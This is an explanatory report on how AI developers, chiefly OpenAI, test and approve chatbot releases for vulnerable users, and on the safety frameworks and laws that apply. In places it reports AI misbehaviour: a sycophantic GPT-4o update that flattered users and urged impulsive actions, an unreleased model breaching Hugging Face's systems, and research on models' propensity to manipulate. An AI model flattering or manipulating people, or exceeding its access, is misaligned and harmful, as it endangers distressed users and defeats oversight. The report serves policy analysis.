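# How AI companies decide whether a consumer chatbot is safe enough to release to vulnerable users

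## What is released, who is at risk and who decides

A consumer chatbot is a program that anyone can talk to in ordinary language on a phone or in a browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for homework, computer code and letters, and some tell them about loneliness, illness or wanting to die. Before a company releases a new version, someone has to judge whether it will handle those conversations well enough. OpenAI has described in some detail how it makes that judgment, partly because one of its releases went wrong in public.

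### The model, the product and the update

A chatbot is built around a language model, software that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes each reply. Companies usually give a new model a name and a launch date, and publicise its release.

The company builds a product around the model. ChatGPT can remember facts from earlier chats and speak aloud, and it has settings that depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also lists classifiers, which check text, images and audio for forbidden material, and a router, which can move a conversation showing acute distress to a different model than the one the user picked. Two people typing the same words may therefore get different replies, and tests of the model alone will miss some of what users experience.

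ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is a release of this product layer. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, describe it as a mode that starts automatically, not a separate app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to those whom the company's software estimates to be under 18 from how they use their accounts. It adds break reminders, stricter content rules and more alerts to parents. Such features can fail even when the model behaves well. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, and no alert arrived.

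Companies also replace the model inside a product that people already use, often under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI did not announce the update of 25 April 2025 in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of truth or their interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version. A person who confided in ChatGPT every day could have found its manner changed overnight without having chosen a new product, so an update like this needs a release decision as much as a new model does.

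### Vulnerable users and three areas of harm

A vulnerable user is a person more likely than most to be harmed by a chatbot's reply, such as a minor or someone who is suicidal, psychotic, manic or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. All of these conditions except youth can come and go within weeks. The company may have a user's age on file, but it usually learns of a crisis only from what the person types.

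OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sorts the harms into three areas, one of which is suicide and self-harm. A chatbot can fail here by encouraging a person to hurt or kill themselves, supplying dangerous information, missing a hint, or carrying on pleasantly without pointing to a crisis line or another person. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to professional help, and in 2025 it revised its rules to call for closer attention to indirect signs of risk.

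Another risk is that a chatbot will reinforce delusion or mania. The Australian Psychological Society, reporting on OpenAI's work, cites definitions from two health organisations: psychosis involves alterations of thinking, beliefs, emotions and perception, and symptoms of mania include grandiose ideas, increased energy and a reduced need for sleep. The main danger is that the chatbot agrees with the user. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains that delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Sycophancy is a nuisance to someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan, but it is much more serious for someone who believes that aircraft are following them.

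Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI distinguishes it from healthy engagement, so liking the chatbot or using it often does not count by itself. It is probably the hardest of the three to detect in a single reply, since every message in a harmful pattern may be kind and sensible on its own.

OpenAI's baseline safety tests, which it runs on every new model before release, have long covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 the company said that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The under-18 tests that it began publishing in 2026 also cover eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods.

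### How many people this concerns

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of trouble in a given week. In February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. By September the company was announcing 1.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The table multiplies the 2025 shares by both totals.

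| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 900 million | At 1.2 billion | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
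| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

These head counts are rough. OpenAI measured the shares before the user base reached either total, and the mix of users may have changed since. The company called the shares an initial analysis that might change significantly, because it has to accept some false alarms to find conversations this rare. Adding up the rows would also count some people twice, since one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and attachment.

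The user totals may also be too high. As Radar Digital explains, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so a person who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, but if it does, the table overstates the number of distinct people. Anyone who reads the weekly figures as yearly totals could make the opposite error. A crisis may last days or weeks, so more people will go through one in a year than in any single week.

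The estimates count people who showed signs of distress or attachment while using ChatGPT, not people harmed by a chatbot, and many of those counted may have received a good reply. They still show that a failure affecting a tiny fraction of users can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports figures OpenAI has published on teenagers' use of the chatbot. Teens average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The low average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but it gives little information about the small group of very heavy users, where one would look first for emotional reliance.

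### The documents behind a release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's main one, the Preparedness Framework, covers "the most serious risks from advanced AI systems" (OpenAI, 2026). A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers catastrophic risks as defined in California law and systemic risks as defined in European Union law. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put the model at the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A chatbot could handle suicidal users badly without coming near such a threshold.

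A behaviour policy is the set of written rules for how a model should respond. OpenAI's public policy is the Model Spec, which includes principles for users under 18. OpenAI supplements it with more detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that explain how to recognise a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. The company uses these guides to train the model and then to track how well it performs, so an error in a guide can affect both the model's behaviour and the test meant to detect faults in that behaviour.

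A system card is a report, published by the developer alongside a model, that describes the model's safety tests and their results. It is often the closest an outsider gets to the evidence behind a launch, though the developer chooses what to include. In 2025 OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". Smaller updates got release notes, and the company admitted those for the GPT-4o updates had contained too little information. It promised to explain known limitations in future, even for incremental changes.

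### From trained model to public launch

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, which is called pre-training, and then shape its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI says its models begin post-training by learning from examples of ideal responses. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the company scores them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly scored responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, among other things. Giving too much weight to user approval relative to the other signals teaches the model to please people.

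The result is a candidate for release. In its account of May 2025 OpenAI listed these checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run the candidate on fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality.
- Spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends.
- Safety evaluations, including the model's answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models these extend to severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
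- Red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI reserved this for its most advanced models and for risky new product features.
- An A/B test, a trial in which some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares their behaviour. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

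Only some of these checks could stop a release. A test or concern is launch-blocking if the company must resolve it before release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Someone in a manic episode is not trying to trick the model, and a reply that contains nothing forbidden can still harm them. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as those involving personality and deception, as launch-blocking too, even where it could not measure them precisely.

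If the candidate passes, the company rolls it out and monitors its use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the development and release of OpenAI's most advanced models into research, internal deployment and external deployment, so employees work with a model before the public does.

It is less clear who gives the final approval. OpenAI wrote of the April 2025 update that "we decided to launch the model", and named no person or committee. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can require changes to a release or halt it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the company's restructuring. The coalition cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had on many other occasions asked for more information before its final review. Because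 it has rarely asked for delays, the committee probably leaves most decisions about routine updates to the company's staff.

### Why the decision is hard

The harms are rare, so the most natural test, trying the new version on some users, can miss them. Suppose 100,000 people receive it for a week. At OpenAI's estimated rates, about 150 of them will show explicit signs of suicidal intent and about 70 will show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the old version answered 5% of the suicidal group badly and the new one 10%, seven or eight more people would get a bad answer. (The trial size and both failure rates are invented for illustration.) Average satisfaction among 100,000 users would not reveal the difference. Ratings might even favor the worse version, since a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up. This is one reason OpenAI also tests its models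 before release on conversations it has picked for their difficulty.

The harms can also be irreversible, since rolling back to the old model cannot undo an injury or death that happened while the new one was in use.

It is also hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a user's death. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will attempt suicide whatever software they use, and someone already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis. A death that follows long conversations with ChatGPT is therefore grounds for investigation but does not by itself prove that the chatbot caused it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a California court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The claims in those cases are allegations, and OpenAI has responded that the situations are complex and involve many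 factors that the initial filings often leave out. Companies have to make launch decisions before the courts resolve these cases.

A company also cannot avoid the problem by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died. A flat refusal might have ended the only conversations in which she was speaking openly. But the chatbot could not do what a friend or therapist could have done with the same knowledge, and talking to it may have made it easier for her to tell nobody else. One case is not enough to decide which of these worries should weigh more.

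Clinicians do not always agree on the right reply. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated model responses for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

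## Working out which commitments and laws cover mental-health harm

A company deciding whether a model is fit for vulnerable users has to start with what it has promised and what the law requires. The natural place to look is its safety framework, where a developer comes closest to promising to hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The table covers five of them. The entries for Meta and xAI describe the frameworks they published in 2025.

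| Company | Risks it tracks | What triggers action | Self-harm, delusion or dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Outside; OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The model reaches a "Critical" or, for some risks, a lower "Tracked" capability level | Manipulation only, and only at severe scale |
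| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The model reaches a capability or usage threshold | Outside |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The model would give significant or unique help towards a catastrophe | Outside |
| xAI | Biological, chemical and cyber weapons, loss of control | The model complies with too many dangerous requests, or lies too often, in tests | Outside |

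### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023), the framework limited a model's development and deployment according to its risk level and created a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety measures. OpenAI rated models for risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Fortune (2025) recounts that the company would not release a model rated above "medium" risk. GPT-4o was the first big launch under these rules, and Sun Journal reported that OpenAI compressed the tests into one week.

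Persuasion was the category closest to mental health. To reach the top level, a model had to be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model far too weak to sway most people might still push someone who was already suicidal to act on it, so the category would probably have been poor at detecting mental-health harms. It did require the company to examine, before each major release, how a model's words could change what people believe and do.

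In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk areas it tracks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model has Critical capability if it opens an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

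The company said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole and the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle these risks through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Almost all of these measures are about politics. The company mentions emotional well-being only in passing, as something it continues to study.

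Could suicide or delusion qualify as a tracked area under the 2025 rules? OpenAI sets five criteria, and they give a mixed answer:

- Plausible: there must be a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person provides one.
- Measurable: the company must be able to test for the capability behind the harm. OpenAI already tests replies about suicide, though these tests measure how a model behaves and not what it is capable of.
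- Severe: thousands of people must die or suffer grave injury. OpenAI does not require this to happen in one event, so many separate deaths could in principle count.
- Net new: the outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021. People encouraged each other to self-harm online long before then, but nobody had a confidant that could talk to a billion people at any hour.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm must be felt at once or be impossible to head off. Each death is irreversible, but the company can interrupt a series of them with a rollback.

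The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet. A company that wanted to include suicide could argue that it meets the other four.

Even then, the method would be a bad fit. The framework applies to releases with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold, and it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days after publishing these rules. The update made the model more flattering but didn't improve its ability to design weapons, so the framework didn't require a review. OpenAI also runs its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out the most that a determined adversary could extract. To assess the risk to a suicidal user, the company needs to know how the ordinary version tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it.

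OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in the separate Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. It describes harmful manipulation there as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release instead of testing each model beforehand. That may be sensible for propaganda campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but it is less reassuring for a person in crisis, who may come to harm before anyone notices a pattern.

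On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced another change, a rewrite of its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to the company's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the planned improvements as closer monitoring, stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and tighter security during training. Mental health is not among the reasons or the planned improvements. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Nothing OpenAI announced in those two months suggests that the new rules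 will cover harm to individuals.

### Could Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold catch one-to-one harm?

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company kept that threshold in version 3.1, dated April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this version as the only update released without a press release.

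A model reaches the threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if, over the course of interactions, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. The company describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

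Much of this wording would fit a private conversation. Delusions can deepen over weeks of chatting, and a suicidal crisis is a high-stakes context in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Even the condition about scale does not entirely exclude these harms, because a small risk to each user, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could add up to severe expected harm.

Google DeepMind's framework puts manipulation under misuse, which a footnote defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's capabilities to cause harm. Someone who used Gemini to push large numbers of vulnerable people towards self-harm would be a threat actor. Usually, though, no threat actor is involved. A distressed person talks to a chatbot, and it agrees with things it should have questioned. The framework has another branch for misaligned models, but its thresholds concern models that undermine human control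 or speed up AI research. So the manipulation threshold, as written, could cover an organised campaign against vulnerable users but not the far more common failure.

Dropping the requirement of a threat actor and adding a lower threshold are small changes that would bring Google DeepMind's framework closer to covering mental-health harm. The company already has a lower threshold for weapons, a "Tracked Capability Level" that covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. It leaves open the possibility of adding such levels for other risks.

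The company's research on manipulation is broader than its threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without such explicit instructions. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. They studied how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model resorts to it (propensity). Propensity is the more useful measure for vulnerable users because it could reveal a model that manipulates people without being asked to. But the participants were research volunteers, so the results may be a poor guide to how someone who is psychotic would respond.

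### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times since 2023, most recently in July 2026. The policy defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up whole teams of researchers. Anthropic says other risks also matter to it and assigns them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

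The February 2026 rewrite of the policy also changed the kind of commitment Anthropic makes. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its plans as a company from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better on balance than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That seems right, though the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm commitments to hold the company to.

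Meta's 2025 framework was similar to OpenAI's. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it before reducing the risk, and if the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta would stop developing it. The framework had no provisions that applied to a chatbot's conversation with a lonely teenager.

xAI took an unusual approach in August 2025 by setting limits on what its models do in tests. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test set, and to lie less than half the time on a benchmark for honesty under pressure. The second limit is very loose. Still, this is the form that a mental-health threshold would need to take, because it measures behaviour. xAI could have set a maximum rate of bad replies to suicidal users in the same way, and did not.

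### Where the mental-health commitments are

Companies make promises about suicide, delusion and dependence in other documents, including behaviour policies and system cards. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of OpenAI's October 2025 work on distress, but OpenAI published it 24 days after putting the improved model into ChatGPT.

Usage policies set out what customers may do with a product. OpenAI's policy forbids using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. This gives the company grounds to close the account of someone trying to hurt others. It helps little when the customer is the person at risk, because they haven't broken any rule that anyone would want to enforce against them.

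Blog posts contain much of the rest, including the promise to add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests and the commitment to treat behavioural problems as launch-blocking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday struggles as well as emergencies. This work is useful, but a blog post has no version number or change log, and the company can abandon a promise without publishing a revision. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) lists changes to its scaling policy by date and, for most versions, links to a marked-up copy.

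### Four kinds of commitment

It helps to ask of any such promise what would count as breaking it. Most fall into four kinds.

A threshold commitment ties a decision to a finding about the model. OpenAI, for example, says "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI's leadership judges whether they do, so even this kind of commitment leaves room for discretion. The closest equivalent for mental health is the commitment to block a launch over behavioural problems such as sycophancy, which doesn't specify a score at which a launch must stop.

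A procedural commitment is a promise to carry out a step. For example, OpenAI writes, "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations," which are automated capability tests. These promises are the easiest to check. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that during the first year under its policy it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, so such promises are also fairly easy to loosen. Adding emotional reliance to the baseline tests is a procedural commitment, which OpenAI can keep by running the test, whatever the result.

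A disclosure commitment is a promise to publish something. OpenAI says it "will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise that information. The mental-health counterpart is OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, to explain the known limitations of even its incremental updates. A company could keep such a promise by publishing a bad result, and in practice the prospect of having to publish one may be what makes the promise effective.

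Aspirations are goals that a company can miss without breaking its word. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it will grade its own progress towards them. When OpenAI announced MentalHealthBench, it wrote that its research focuses on helping models "respond with care across a wide range of needs", but no test result could show that the company had failed to focus on this.

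By this count, mental health has procedural and disclosure commitments, many aspirations and one threshold with no numerical value. Weapons and cyberattacks have written capability thresholds, a named group that reviews the evidence and, at OpenAI, a rule to halt development in some circumstances.

### Should a framework for catastrophes cover frequent individual harm?

OpenAI argues against this by saying that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A review group that has to consider every complaint about a chatbot's tone may have less time for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o often, and a heavy review of each update might have delayed improvements as well as mistakes.

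A strict rule could also distort the model. If a company may not release a chatbot whose rate of bad replies about suicide exceeds a set limit, it can meet that limit by making the chatbot flatly refuse to discuss the subject, and the test would not detect the drawbacks of refusing. This is less of a problem for weapons, because very few people have a legitimate need for help making one.

The first argument in favour is the possible scale of the harm. Suppose that 1.8 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is the higher of the estimates given earlier, and that a chatbot's reply leads to an otherwise avoidable death for one in every 50,000 of them, which is an invented rate. That would be 36 deaths a week and nearly 1,900 a year. The total would pass 50 within two weeks, the number of deaths that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses as a mark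 of severe harm, but it would not count under the framework because the deaths must arise from "a single incident". Nobody knows the true rate, and it could be far lower, or the chatbot could prevent more deaths than it causes. But a company that does not know whether its product causes this much harm has a reason to find out before each release.

The frameworks also include oversight procedures that mental-health promises lack. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a written report on each covered model and recommends what to do, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations. It is hard to see why these procedures should cover a hypothetical attack but not a kind of harm that already appears in court filings.

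The objections to adding suicide to the existing list of catastrophic risks seem strong, but they seem weak against creating a separate framework with the same structure. A separate framework could limit the rates of both bad replies and needless refusals, which would address the worry about distortion, and it could cover personality updates that add no new capabilities. Its main disadvantage would be legal, since lawmakers have so far attached duties to the frameworks for catastrophic risk.

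### What the law requires

Two groups of laws matter here. Laws on companion chatbots deal directly with suicide, while laws on the developers of the most powerful models deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Subject | Main enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Injured users, by lawsuit |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Companion chatbots | State attorney general |
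| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Severe risk from frontier models | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages since February 2025 | AI systems and general-purpose models | European Commission and national authorities |

SB 243 addresses mental-health harm most directly. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT remembers earlier chats, and people confide in it, so a company would be unwise to assume that a general-purpose chatbot falls outside the definition.

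Operators of companion chatbots may not let them talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. A user who suffers an injury from a violation can sue for damages.

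The law places a real but modest condition on release. It sets no standard for how reliably the protocol must work, so a company could comply with one that misses many indirect hints. It does not cover delusion or mania, and its only measure against dependence is the break reminder, which is required only for known minors. The word "known" matters because a company that estimates its users' ages with software may learn that a user is a minor, when it could previously have claimed not to know.

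New York's shorter companion law requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. This definition gives makers of general-purpose chatbots slightly more room to argue that they are exempt.

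GovAI counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on companies' own safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and involves particular kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Even a long series of separate suicides would fall outside this definition, because the deaths would not come from a single incident or involve the kinds of conduct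 the law lists.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53. If a company put a mental-health threshold in such a document, the attorney general might be able to enforce it, although no court has settled how far the duty to comply extends beyond catastrophic risk. That possibility is a reason for campaigners to ask for a threshold and for company lawyers to advise against one. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties on large developers, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also focuses on very large-scale harm.

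Two parts of the EU AI Act could apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI also presents its Frontier Governance Framework as its summary for this purpose. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code names four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the sample framework in METR (2025) includes a step for identifying any that are specific to the model. A developer could use that step to name emotional reliance among hundreds of millions of users as a systemic risk.

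The Act's list of prohibited practices is probably more important for individuals. Since February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to offer an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Harm to a single person is enough, and the ban covers systems that have this effect even if the company did not intend it. A child would clearly belong to a protected group, and so might someone with a long-term psychotic illness. Someone in a brief suicidal crisis may not, because the Act borrows a definition of disability that refers to long-term impairments. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot that merely agrees with a person's delusion "exploits" their vulnerability.

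None of these five laws requires a company to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal or dependent minor before releasing it to minors. California came close in 2025 with AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. A company could hardly have claimed that its chatbot met this standard without extensive testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, arguing that its restrictions were so broad that they might effectively ban minors from using these products.

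## Writing the rules for conversations about suicide, delusion and dependence

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, but neither state defines a good reply. Each company has to write its own definition before it can test its chatbot's replies. A grader needs to know, for example, whether a kind reply that leaves out the helpline passes. Without a written standard, two graders may score the same reply differently and have no basis for deciding which score is right.

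### Five ways to respond when a user mentions suicide

The simplest rule is to refuse to discuss suicide. A model that follows this rule cannot give out dangerous information about suicide or come to agree with a hopeless person, and a tester can check the rule in seconds. But the evidence contradicts one traditional argument for silence, which is that talking about suicide might plant the idea. In a randomised trial of more than 2,300 high-school students, Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) asked only half of them about suicide, and those students were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than the rest. The trial tested a questionnaire, not a chatbot, but it weakens the case for refusing.

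A second option is to give a helpline number and stop. Crisis lines do seem to help. A 2007 study by Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers' intent to die fell during calls to American crisis lines, although the study had no comparison group. But the person still has to make the call. OpenAI treats a bare referral as a failure. Its February 2025 Model Spec includes, as an example of a violation, a reply in which the model explains that it is not a therapist and passes on a number (OpenAI, 2025).

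The model can also stay in the conversation and support the user by acknowledging their feelings, asking about them and continuing to suggest other people to talk to. The best evidence for sustained support comes from human care. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied suicidal patients in emergency departments for US veterans. Where staff wrote a safety plan with patients and phoned them afterwards, about 3% showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5% at sites that gave usual care. The trained staff could notice a patient getting worse, but a chatbot may not, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to say something harmful or to take the place of other people.

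Handing the conversation to a trained person would avoid much of this risk, but it would take a very large staff. By the higher estimate given earlier, 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each spoke to a counsellor once, for an assumed 20 minutes, the company would need more than 10,000 counsellors talking for eight hours a day, seven days a week.

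Finally, the company can alert a parent, a friend or the police. This may be the only useful step when someone is in immediate danger and refuses help. But suicidal crises are rare, so even a good detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of suicidal users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others (both rates are invented). Among a million users, about 1,500 of whom show explicit signs, it would send roughly 1,350 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. False alerts expose private conversations, and even a correct alert may reach a parent who is contributing to the crisis. Users who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot.

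A policy can combine these options. The evidence seems to favour a model that withholds dangerous details, keeps talking and urges the user more and more firmly to turn to another person, with alerts for the most serious cases. It is much harder to write a rule for when the chatbot has been a user's main listener for too long.

### What counts as a good reply at OpenAI

More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations in 2025, and some wrote ideal replies. OpenAI has published only a brief description of its taxonomies, the detailed guides beneath the Model Spec, so its worked examples are the best indication of where it draws the lines.

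For suicide and self-harm, the model should look for indirect signs as well as explicit statements. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who has lost their job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy an everyday item possibly linked to self-harm. A reply that offers sympathy and then answers the question violates the spec. Some people who ask such a question will have an innocent reason and may find the concern intrusive, which OpenAI evidently considers acceptable.

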